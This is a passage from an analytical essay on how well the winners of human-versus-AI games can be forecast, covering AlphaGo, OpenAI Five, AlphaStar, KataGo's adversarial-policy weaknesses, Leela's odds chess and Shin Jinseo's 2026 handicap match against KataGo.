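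Forecasts about OpenAI Five are better documented. In August 2018 it played a public match, the Benchmark, against five strong players, four of whom had been professionals. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* collected forecasts at the event. A player known as Fogged put his team's chances at "20 percent", his teammate Merlini said "not zero", and Filip Wolski of OpenAI thought the match could go either way. The program won the first two games of the best-of-three. Fogged then lowered his estimate to about 5% for a rematch in which the program chose its own heroes.

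He also forecast that the program would beat the professionals at The International, the game's main annual tournament, later that month. It lost both games there, first to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and then to a team of Chinese stars.

Fogged had recent first-hand experience of the program, which the Go professionals of 2016 did not have, but his forecast was still wrong. He was extrapolating to better opponents and an unfamiliar version of the game. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes the new opponents as significantly better than the Benchmark team, and a third party now chose the heroes. At the Benchmark, each hero had an invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items to it, and the constant supply of healing items let the program's heroes attack almost without a pause. At The International, each team shared one courier, which could die, and the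 program had trained with this rule for only six days. OpenAI doesn't believe the courier change caused the defeats.

OpenAI's staff made the better forecast. In a thread about the defeats, the writer gwern quotes an interview that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman gave before one of the games. An internal poll had put the chance of winning below 50%. Brockman explained that the team usually began playing opponents when the program was about at their level, and that it overtook them a week or two later. The staff had seen this happen several times, so they knew how strong the program was and how fast it was improving. Gwern listed the program's blind spots but still gave it "decent odds" of winning at the next International, partly because its results were improving with more training.

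The program won sooner than that, beating OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI attributes the improvement to eight times as much training compute, the number of calculations used in training. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the one that had lost at The International, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 1,200 points. OpenAI warns that this figure overstates the improvement, because the games used the current rules and the old version had trained on earlier ones.

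Days after the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against the program. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 teams. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts abandoned games as wins for the program, and people abandoned 3,140 of them, some as soon as both sides had their heroes. Without those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. A forecast that it would beat the next team to sign up was about as safe as a forecast in a competitive game can be. The results give less evidence of how it would do against professionals, since most of the public is much weaker than OG.

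Fogged and the Go professionals erred in opposite directions for the same reason. Both assumed that an earlier result would hold for a different opponent, a different version of the program or different rules. The winner was fairly easy to forecast once a program had a record against comparable opponents under the same conditions, but before that even experts often picked the wrong side. This pattern comes from only a handful of matches, too few to measure a success rate.

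### The programs' estimates of their own chances

AlphaGo and OpenAI Five also forecast the outcomes of their games, and these forecasts are easy to misread. Halfway through Ke Jie's second game against AlphaGo, AlphaGo's estimate was that the position was perfectly balanced. David Silver said afterwards that the estimate had, if anything, favoured Ke in the opening and had shown a win for AlphaGo only towards the end. Yet AlphaGo Master was an enormous favourite based on the ratings.

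The value network learned from self-play games, so its estimates are for games in which both sides continue to play roughly as AlphaGo does. A position it rates as even is still very good for AlphaGo against a weaker player, because the network has no information about the opponent.

OpenAI Five's estimates have the same limitation. Its network had an output for the probability of winning, which engineers used to choose heroes (OpenAI, 2018). They built an artificial first moment of play for each of the 11 million possible pairs of line-ups and read off the estimate. Since the players had done nothing yet, the estimate could depend only on which heroes were on each side. The estimates at the Benchmark were as follows.

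| Benchmark game | Estimate once both sides had heroes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Program won in under 22 minutes |
| 2 | 76.2% | Program won in under 25 minutes |
| 3 | 2.9% | Program lost in under 36 minutes |

Human observers had thought the line-ups in the first game were about even. The quick win doesn't prove them wrong, because a stronger team can win quickly with an even line-up. The third game is more informative because the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for OpenAI Five, and it lost to the same human team it had just beaten twice. Its estimated chance of winning still rose as high as 17% during the game. OpenAI Five's chance of winning therefore depended heavily on its heroes, and a single rating averages over those differences.

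These estimates also need continued training to stay accurate. They were worthless for the games at The International. Brockman said that the output had got worse, probably because the team had stopped training it in order to improve the play. By the OG match it was working again. The program put its chance of winning the first game at 52.8% when hero selection began, and OG's first choice raised that to 65.1%. The estimate dipped about five minutes into play, when OG killed several of the program's heroes, and reached 95% at around 18 minutes. One of OG's later hero choices was Riki, which people play very differently from OpenAI Five, so an estimate that comes from self-play may well misjudge how useful Riki is to a human team.

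### Forecasting strength before anyone has played

Calculating a rating requires games, but the rating itself can sometimes be forecast. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex. Players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own opposite sides wins. Hex is convenient here because the board can be any size. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and played them against each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and Jones set its rating to zero.

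For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating that any network had reached. Between random play and perfect play, those best ratings lie close to

R = 510 · log₁₀ C − 430 · n − 4,400

where C is the number of calculations used in training and n is the length of the board's side. On a 9×9 board, 10^15 calculations give a rating of about −620 and 10^16 give about −110. In round numbers, ten times the compute adds 500 points. Doubling it adds 150, enough to win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two in three. The line stops at zero, because nobody can improve on perfect play.

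Jones had wondered whether strength would jump when a network learned some key insight, but found no jumps. A curve fitted only to the smaller boards also predicted the results on larger ones. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones's formula, like the Elo formula, contains nothing about how to play, but it forecasts results even for players that haven't been built yet.

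Jones also mentions a toy game in which this is easy to explain. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice the opponent's compute wins exactly two-thirds of the time, though nobody can predict the winning number. Jones says the resemblance to Hex may be a coincidence, and the fit is loose, since ten times the compute adds 400 rating points in the toy game and 500 in Hex.

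The slope doesn't transfer from one game to another. With the Hex slope, OpenAI Five's eightfold increase in compute would have added about 460 Elo points, for a 93% score against the earlier version, but OpenAI measured 99.9%. The formula also compares networks only with one another and with perfect play. DeepMind could have drawn an equally smooth curve for AlphaGo in February 2016 without knowing where Lee Sedol ranked on it.

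### Whether one number can capture strength

Another limitation Jones names is that Elo ratings assume strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, each beats one of the others and loses to the third, so all three have the same rating. The Elo formula therefore forecasts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every game, although every result is certain.

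*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go also contains such a cycle, with at least 2^1000 strategies. Each strategy beats the one before it, and the first beats the last. In the proof, the players use their early moves as a code. Each player places stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that identifies it. Both then look up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose, by resigning if necessary. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a cycle of this size.

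Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody trying to win plays like that. They suggest that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the amount of cycling among players of similar strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

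To test this, they sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly search programs that looked ahead to different depths, including some that tried to lose. They sorted the players into layers. The first layer holds the players one would need to mix between to be safe against everybody in the sample. Removing them and repeating the procedure gives each later layer. A large layer means a lot of cycling. The real-world games included StarCraft II, with players taken from AlphaStar's training. In these games, the layers were largest in the middle and shrank towards both ends, but even on a 3×3 Go board the strongest layer contained several players.

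*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in human games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The subject came up again in November 2025 in an exchange over Yudkowsky's chess parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. In the story, Tessa defends ratings against Mr. Humman by comparing two players position by position. She argues that the stronger player's likely move is better in most positions, and that these small advantages add up to a rating lead. The blogger apriiori, in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, replies that which move is better depends on the opponent. Elite players prepare openings that a computer rates as slightly inferior when they expect a particular opponent to be unready for them. In principle, one could even memorise a winning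 sequence against any chess program that always replies in the same way.

In that last example, the memoriser beats the program, the program beats a club player, and the club player beats the memoriser, because the memoriser knows nothing else. Apriiori is right that Tessa's account leaves out such cycles, but also grants that ratings work most of the time, which is all that an outcome forecast needs. A difference in style might be worth a hundred rating points or so between well-matched players, but it would have to be worth more than a thousand to give Ke Jie an even chance.

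Cycles don't explain the bad forecasts for Lee Sedol's match either, since those experts had underestimated AlphaGo. The narrow tip of the spinning top means there are fewer cycles among the strongest players, which supports forecasts about players built to beat everyone. But Czarnecki and colleagues' search programs were not built to defeat one particular strong opponent, and a player built for that purpose could be weak against everyone else.

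## Handicaps and targeted opponents: where forecasts of the winner failed

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy, a player that learns to exploit one program's errors and little else, against the Go program KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that it won more than 97% of its games with KataGo searching deeply enough to beat any professional, although amateurs could beat the adversarial policy.

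The attacker, KataGo and an amateur who beat the attacker form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because the amateur would lose to KataGo practically every time. Unlike the players in Czarnecki and colleagues' proof, none of the three loses on purpose. By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so someone who knew only the attacker's games would rate it 600 points above KataGo and the amateur higher still.

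### How the attacker beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained the attacker only on games against it. Like KataGo, the attacker combines a network with a tree search. In self-play, a program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the same way it does. The attacker's search instead uses its own network for its own turns and KataGo's network for KataGo's turns, so it can steer towards positions that KataGo handles badly. An attacker that lost every game would have nothing to learn from, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

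The first successful attacker won on a scoring technicality. The researchers used rules common in computer Go, which count every stone still on the board at the end as alive. KataGo would pass while a few hopeless enemy stones still stood in its territory, the attacker would pass too, and KataGo would lose on the count. Two human players would have agreed to remove those stones. Go players objected that this had little to do with Go, and the researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a second attacker.

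The second attacker wins by capturing stones. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring if it responded in time, but its estimate of its chances stays high and it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The captured ring is often big enough to decide the game.

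Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play. The attacker's moves look pointless to someone who doesn't know about the ring, but understanding it let Pelrine find similar moves in new positions. Knowing how to beat KataGo this way doesn't explain how it plays well.

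KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two others. In the second, they alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo against it, over several rounds. In the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, with a type that can relate distant points directly, since the error might have come from passing information around a closed loop. Some of the defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

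Volunteers were still collecting KataGo's errors in 2026, as the Go teacher Nate Morse described in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz for Lantz's blog, Donkeyspace. Members of an online computer-Go group are delighted when someone finds a position where KataGo misjudges whether a group of stones will live, usually in a very complicated fight, because they can train KataGo on it. This training fixes known errors, but forecasters can't tell from it how many are left. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker with enough computing power and a fixed copy of the program would find another.

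The forecast "KataGo will beat this amateur" is very safe for an amateur who has never heard of the ring, but it was likely to fail against Pelrine. A forecaster could not have seen this from his general strength at Go or from KataGo's record against professionals, none of whom had been trying to build a ring.

### Upsets in the matches

Lee Sedol had no copy of AlphaGo to practise against, and he had lost the first three games in Seoul. In the fourth, he played White, and his position looked poor until move 78, when he wedged a stone between Black's stones in the centre. According to Cade Metz's *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Wired, 2016), AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing there at one in ten thousand.

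AlphaGo's search rarely explores moves to which its policy network assigns a very low probability. AlphaGo had therefore probably spent very little of its search on the consequences of move 78 before Lee played it, and it failed to predict the move.

Hassabis posted on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had gone wrong on its reply, move 79. Its estimated chance of winning was still about 70% then and dropped only around move 87. Between moves 87 and 101, AlphaGo played a run of moves that commentators thought were terrible, and it later resigned. Fortune (2016) quotes Hassabis calling the loss valuable for finding the program's weaknesses.

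The terrible moves arise because AlphaGo plays to maximise its chance of winning. Once it is losing against good replies, every sensible move scores badly. A crude threat can then score better, because the opponent fails to answer it in some simulated lines or because the exchange delays the damage past the point where the search stops. A professional answers the threat at once, and the program has wasted a move or made its position worse.

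AlphaGo's mistakes in game four are the clearest evidence from the Seoul match against claim (c), that a surprising move should raise an observer's confidence that the player will win. They were as strange as the moves people had come to admire in game two. A spectator who had decided after game two to trust any odd move from AlphaGo would have become more confident just as its play was getting worse. The commentators correctly identified these mistakes, although they had wrongly called move 37 a mistake in game two.

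The two cases differed in AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which the DeepMind team could see but the commentators couldn't. A strange move is a better sign when the estimate puts the program ahead than when the estimate has just collapsed. This rule would have given no warning at move 79, because the estimate was still comfortably high.

Later analysis with stronger programs found a reply that would have refuted move 78. It was still the right move against AlphaGo, which didn't find that reply.

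Lee's win went against forecasts that AlphaGo would win that game, but it was consistent with a sensible forecast of the match. A player with an 80% chance of winning each game will lose at least one of five games about two-thirds of the time. Lee lost the fifth game, so he apparently hadn't found a repeatable way to win.

#### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live game in January 2019, after losing all five of their private games the month before. He kept using a flying transport to drop a couple of powerful ground units at the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army home to chase them off, and the transport flew away. A person would probably have left a few defenders behind or built something to shoot the transport down. AlphaStar kept marching its army back and forth, which gave MaNa time to build an army that could beat it.

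His win doesn't necessarily mean that he had worked AlphaStar out. He had played a different version of the program in each of the five earlier games, and the live game was against another new one. The new version had to move a camera around the map to see what was happening, as people do, and had trained that way for only seven days. The earlier versions could take in everything visible at once, so the 5–0 score came from games played under different conditions. He also had more experience against AlphaStar by the live game, and one game can't show whether that or the change in the program mattered more.

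OpenAI Five's public games provide better evidence that some people found a method. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that 3,193 teams took part. The 42 wins against OpenAI Five came from 29 teams. If the wins had been spread at random among all the teams, nearly every win would have gone to a different one. The repeat winners must therefore have been unusually strong, been unusually persistent or had a trick that worked more than once, but the totals aren't enough to tell which.

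OpenAI's 2017 post *More on Dota 2* describes a trick that worked against its earlier one-against-one program. Each side in Dota 2 regularly receives a wave of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps. A human player could provoke the enemy's creeps as they appeared and get them to follow. By doing this repeatedly, the human ended up leading dozens of them around the map while the program gradually lost its position. The program had beaten several of the world's best players, but it had presumably never faced this trick in self-play.

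### Odds chess

In 2023 the blogger titotal played chess against Stockfish at queen odds, meaning Stockfish started without its queen, and won most of the games. This fits the common intuition that a big enough head start beats superior skill. But Stockfish's losses don't show that every program would lose to an ordinary player at those odds.

At about the same time, the Leela Chess Zero project began training networks for odds games. By December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a human needed to be close to International Master strength to break even against its queen-odds player in blitz, where each side has a few minutes for the whole game. International Master, the title below grandmaster, normally requires a rating of 2400 from FIDE, the international chess federation. Titotal's result was a sound basis for predicting more games against Stockfish,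 but not games against a program trained for the handicap.

Stockfish would beat the odds networks' style of play in an ordinary game, but it does worse than they do without a queen because it looks for the move that is best against the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so Stockfish chooses one that minimizes the damage. This is often a solid move that is easy for the human to answer.

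Suppose that a program in this situation has two moves. After the solid move, the human has many good replies and will almost certainly find one, so the program's chance of winning stays near zero. The second move gives up another pawn, and only one reply to it is good. A human finds that reply 80% of the time, and after any other reply the program has an even chance. The value of a move against this human is

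V = Σ p(r) · w(r),

where p(r) is the probability that the human plays reply r and w(r) is the program's chance of winning after it. For the second move, that is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. A calculation that assumes the best reply gives both moves a value of zero, and it may prefer the solid one because that loses more slowly. If the program can set ten such problems in a game, the human has only an 11% chance of solving them all.

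To use this formula, a program needs a rough estimate of p(r). A commenter on Jeremy Gillen's post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who warns that some of the details may be wrong, explains that the odds networks trained against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players. The commenter also says that until recently the program got worse if it searched more than about a thousand lines per move, because a longer search rejected its best ideas after finding good replies that a human would probably have missed. Leela Chess Zero's search now looks at more positions once the program is no longer objectively lost and ordinary good chess is enough.

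An observer who analysed the odds player's moves with Stockfish would therefore find many of them bad, and a perfect opponent could indeed punish them. But these moves also win, so claim (c) can hold even for objective mistakes, provided the observer knows what the program has been training for.

#### The Jerusalem tournament

People who play these programs online can cheat or not try hard. The Jerusalem Club held a stricter test on 29 November 2025, when nineteen strong players met at the club and played Leela over the internet, with prize money for wins and draws. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to a dozen games at once.

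Leela gave rook odds in 31 of the 38 games. It won 18 of these, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 71%. Its opponents in these games had an average FIDE rating of 2166, so that score corresponds to a rating of 2321. Many of the opponents were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players tend to improve faster than their ratings, so Leela's true rating at these odds may be higher.

Humans had to play very accurately to win. The Leela Chess Zero project checked the games with Lichess's accuracy score, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's choices, and found that nobody had won with less than 97%. Some players scored 90–92% and lost. The losing moves were seldom obvious blunders. Masters could usually have seen the problem with enough time, but Leela kept the positions so complicated that they eventually missed something.

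The table gives the rating at which a human should score 50% against Leela. The blitz figure for rook odds comes from 59 games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. The Leela Chess Zero team estimated the other figures from the Jerusalem results and earlier games.

| Leela starts without | Human's time | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Blitz | Close to International Master |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | About 2000 |
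| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | About 2400 |
| Rook | 45 minutes + 30 seconds a move | About 2500 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | About 2900 |
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | About 2600 |
| Knight | 45 minutes + 30 seconds a move | About 2700 |

The estimate of 2000 for two-knight odds is the least certain. Leela's five games at those odds gave a rating of only 1743, but the estimate is higher because three of its opponents were 12 or 13 years old and may have been better than their ratings.

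If Leela starts without one of its rooks, a player rated 2600 should beat it in a long game but lose to it in blitz. The usual estimate is that strong players perform about 500 rating points worse in blitz than in long games, but at rook odds the gap was nearly 600. A forecast that a 2600 player will win at rook odds is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the time control.

Even at fixed odds and a fixed time, Leela's performance rating depended on its opponents. Against the titled players alone, it performed at 2417, almost 100 points better than against the whole field. The Leela Chess Zero project explains that the program's settings assume an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so Leela often accepts a draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and give Leela another chance to win.

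#### The players who keep coming back

Leela's odds players have played far more games online, passing a million in December 2025. Gillen had earlier downloaded some of these games and sorted the results by handicap, time limit and the human's rating on Lichess, where they were played. One user had played more than a thousand games, enough to cause a visible spike in one of the graphs.

Gillen thinks the data make Leela look stronger than it is. Players who start winning consistently tend to stop or move to harder odds, while those who are losing often stay interested enough to keep going. Leela also moves quickly, and opponents may copy its pace and play worse than usual. A commenter adds that players may resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. Gillen guessed that the break-even ratings he estimated from the data were a couple of hundred points too high.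 The Jerusalem players had slow games and money at stake, which avoids most of these problems, but they played only 31 games.

Practice against the program also changes a player's chance of winning. A commenter with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2470 played about 70 games against the queen-odds program. They lost the first few, slowly figured out how to beat it, and stopped once their total score was above 50%. Stopping then biases the score slightly upward, but the commenter still improved against this one opponent much faster than anyone improves at chess in general. Nobody could have predicted that improvement from a rating earned in other games.

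Another commenter, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, needed about nine games, one of them a stalemate, to beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter traded pieces at every opportunity. With only a few pieces left, Leela had so few possible moves that a near-beginner could check each one for danger without having to predict which one it would play.

### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

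Shin Jinseo, a South Korean professional and the top-ranked Go player, did much the same at a higher level in July 2026, when he played a best-of-three match in Seoul against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported the games in *Ten Years After Lee Sedol* (2026), *Shin Jinseo Surpasses AI With Two Stones* (2026) and *Shin Jinseo Beats KataGo in Final Game* (2026).

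| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points in 221 moves |

Shin, playing Black, had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5. Morse estimates the total advantage at about 18 points, while professional games are often decided by less than five.

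The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to *Given Two Stones, Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha. The Yangcheng Evening News's *Shin Jinseo Defeats KataGo* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. A program can ordinarily examine likely replies during its opponent's time, and since Shin could think for hours, this would have let KataGo search far more.

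Forecasts for the match differed widely.

| Basis of the forecast | What it implied |
|---|---|
| Position at the start of game 3, as Guancha reports it | 99% for Shin |
| Shin's own aim before the match | Three wins |
| The design of the handicap | Roughly equal chances |
| Korean Go experts, as Yonhap reports them | One win would be a success |
| Professionals' two-stone games against FineArt | About 10% per game for the human |

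The 99% is a computer's judgement of the position. Like AlphaGo's estimates of its own chances, it is nearly useless for forecasting how a human opponent will do. Professionals had been losing from such winning positions for years.

The last row describes those losses. FineArt, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent, gives professionals the same two-stone handicap online and wins about 90% of the games, or slightly less against the very best. If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game, he would win at least two of three about 3% of the time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the handicap and time limits were meant to give both sides equal chances, in which case he would do so half the time. A loss followed by two wins is about 14 times as likely with a 50% chance per game as with a 10% chance.

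The FineArt record was therefore probably a bad guide to this match, though it came from many games at the right handicap. Its human players had about a minute per move and little at stake. Shin had five hours and was playing for a large cash prize and a car. He is also much better than the average professional. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra time helps humans in Go, but if it helps as much as it does in odds chess, the time limit alone could account for much of the difference.

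#### An odd third move

In the first game, KataGo's second stone (move 3) was an unusual, distant approach to a corner. According to Morse's account of an interview with Shin, Shin concluded that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him and not simply the best ones. He played too defensively, decided that he had fallen behind where he should be, and then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, which he lost.

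His suspicion was reasonable, because KataGo has a handicap mode. Morse says it was trained through games between copies with unequal amounts of search, for example 800 simulated lines per move against 50. The copy with more search learns to play aggressive moves that the other can't refute in time. This is the same idea as training Leela against imitations of human players, except that the weaker opponent is a copy of KataGo with less search. Morse also took the move as a sign that the mode was on, but he says elsewhere in the interview that the organisers had turned some of the handicap features down.

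A spectator could therefore interpret the odd move in two ways. If KataGo was playing normally, it presumably rated the move as good against any opponent. If handicap mode was on, the move might be a trap that a careful player could punish. Shin had to reply without knowing which was true, and his uncertainty may have hurt his chances more than the move itself.

#### Making the board smaller

Shin opened the second game with the Flying Dagger, a very long joseki that fills much of a corner. According to the Yangcheng Evening News, he wanted to use up space early so that KataGo would have fewer places to catch up. The sequence is so complicated that professionals still make mistakes in it against each other, but Shin had studied it with KataGo and memorised the correct answers.

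KataGo could not allow for this. Its search treats the sequence as a series of difficult problems that the opponent must solve on the spot, and nothing in its training represents an opponent who has looked up the answers beforehand. So for a few dozen moves Shin could largely foresee the play of a program much stronger than he was, and he used that knowledge to protect his lead. Once the sequence ended, he could no longer foresee KataGo's moves, and he was still the weaker player. KataGo attacked in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was going to lose.

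Shin Jinseo told reporters before the third game that he intended to avoid fights and take secure territory. Seoul Shinmun's *Shin Jinseo's Comeback Win Against KataGo* (2026) credits this strategy with the win. The game had no wild middle-game battle, though Shin attacked at move 80 and turned the strength he gained at the top and centre into territory. He started about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he lost only about seven points over the whole game.

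Seven points is close to normal komi, and Morse notes that in theory Shin could have been competitive playing Black with no komi, though Morse doesn't believe it. He is probably right, because both sides would play differently from an equal position than they did when Shin started with a winning one. A program that starts 18 points behind has to take risks or wait for errors, while in an even game it could simply play well. Shin, meanwhile, could give up a few points for safety.

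Morse also thinks that Shin calculated sequences better than KataGo did in all three games, but that KataGo was far better at judging which of several resulting positions was best. Shin might see that three lines left him ahead by seven, eight or nine points without being able to tell which was which. If Morse is right, a smaller board and fewer fights helped Shin because he had fewer of those judgements to make.

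Some news coverage of the match left out the conditions of the result. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap. The article calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten a KataGo program 14 times in early 2023, without a handicap, though not in an official match. Segye Ilbo more carefully describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

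The sponsors plan a rematch in 2027 with a stronger KataGo. Morse expects the handicap to stay at two stones, with KataGo perhaps calculating during Shin's turns and using its full handicap mode. Anyone forecasting the rematch from the 2–1 score would be assuming that these settings hardly matter. Shin will also have had a year to study KataGo, which he can run at home.

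## Go: move 37 and AlphaGo's other surprising moves

Shin Jinseo couldn't tell what KataGo's odd third move was for, and his doubts hurt his play. Ten years earlier, AlphaGo's most famous move had puzzled Lee Sedol and nearly everyone watching. In the second game in Seoul, on 10 March 2016, Lee, playing White, had just placed a stone on the fourth line of the right side to stake out territory there. AlphaGo answered with move 37, a black stone on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's.

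Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses an enemy stone down towards the edge, and the opponent usually responds by pushing along underneath. The player who makes the shoulder hit gets stones facing the centre, and the opponent gets the territory below. Players normally use it against a stone on the third line, where that territory is only two lines deep. The territory below a fourth-line stone is three lines deep, which was conventionally considered too much to give away. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, the move seemed to grant Lee territory instead of limiting it.

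Michael Redmond, who was commentating in English, at first assumed someone had relayed the move wrongly. Ken Regan, who watched the broadcast, recalls in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that Redmond thought a point three lines further down would be more normal, because a stone there would support Black's other stones. Fan Hui also found the move odd at first, but then called it beautiful and "not a human move". Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply, and Go Magic reports that he acknowledged the move's significance after the game.

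Fan's description is a little exaggerated. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player had heard that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, possibly this one. Another replied that the Japanese professional Takemiya would have approved. When building a huge centre, Takemiya had sometimes played on the 5-5 point against an enemy stone on the 4-4 point, which is also a shoulder hit on the fifth line. The second player cited no specific games, but if he remembered correctly, the idea had precedents and the surprise was that AlphaGo used it in this position.

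### What "one in ten thousand" means

After the match, Google reported that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". This figure is not AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning with the move. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo resigned when that estimate fell below 10%, so it would not have played on at 1 in 10,000.

The figure is an estimate of how likely a human was to play there, made by the policy network that had learned to imitate people. Its training data came from 160,000 games by players ranked sixth to ninth dan on an online server, mostly strong amateurs. More than a third of the positions came from handicap games. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what a top professional would do with two hours on the clock.

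Nobody has watched 10,000 people play from this position, so the one-in-10,000 figure isn't a count. Silver and colleagues tested how often the network's first choice matched the human's move. That test gives little evidence about moves the network ranked near the bottom, so I take the figure to mean only that a human was very unlikely to play the move.

### How the search can choose such a move

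The full formula for the bonus that AlphaGo's search adds to Q, a move's average value so far, is

bonus = c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, the total counts visits to all moves from the same position, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5 for the match against Fan Hui. For a move with P = 0.0001 that the search has never tried, the bonus after 10,000 visits to other moves is

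5 × 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.05,

and after 1,000,000 visits it is

5 × 0.0001 × √1,000,000 = 0.5.

These visit counts are illustrative. Q runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a bonus of 0.05 equals 2.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, and a bonus of 0.5 equals 25.

An invented example shows how the strange move can end up being played. Suppose the obvious move has P = 0.3, 60% of the visits, and a Q of 0.04 (a 52% chance of winning), and the search gives any untried move a Q of 0 (an even chance). After 10,000 visits, the obvious move scores about 0.065 and the strange one 0.05, so the search has still not tried the strange move. At about 15,000 visits, the strange move's score overtakes the obvious one's, and the search tries it for the first time.

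After the search's first visit to the strange move, the move's bonus halves, so further visits depend on a good Q. If the lines through the move average 0.10, a 55% chance of winning, the search keeps returning to it. After about 9,000 more visits, it is the most visited move, and AlphaGo plays it. If the first few lines go badly, the search doesn't return to it for a long time.

The actual numbers for move 37 may have been quite different. AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them in the search, and it is unclear from Google's account whether 1 in 10,000 is the probability before or after rescaling.

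The formula also shows why thinking time matters for unlikely moves. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan attributes a very strange 20th move by White in one self-play game partly to the time limit, which was one to two minutes per move instead of the five seconds in two earlier games. With 12 to 24 times as many visits, the bonus for an untried move is about three and a half to five times as large. Possible replies further down the tree receive far fewer visits, which probably helps explain how AlphaGo could find move 37 but miss Lee's move 78, though both had the same 1 in 10,000 estimate.

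Later programs need much less searching to find move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. David Wu, KataGo's creator, says that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. That network learned from self-play. AlphaGo's network imitated people and gave the move a low probability, so AlphaGo needed search to find it.

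How unpredictable move 37 was therefore depends on the forecaster. Someone who expected AlphaGo to play like a strong amateur would have given the move one chance in 10,000, while someone with a modern KataGo network would have given it one in four without running AlphaGo or looking ahead. Nobody had that network in March 2016, but the difference shows that AlphaGo's moves could in principle be predicted.

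### How much of AlphaGo's play was surprising

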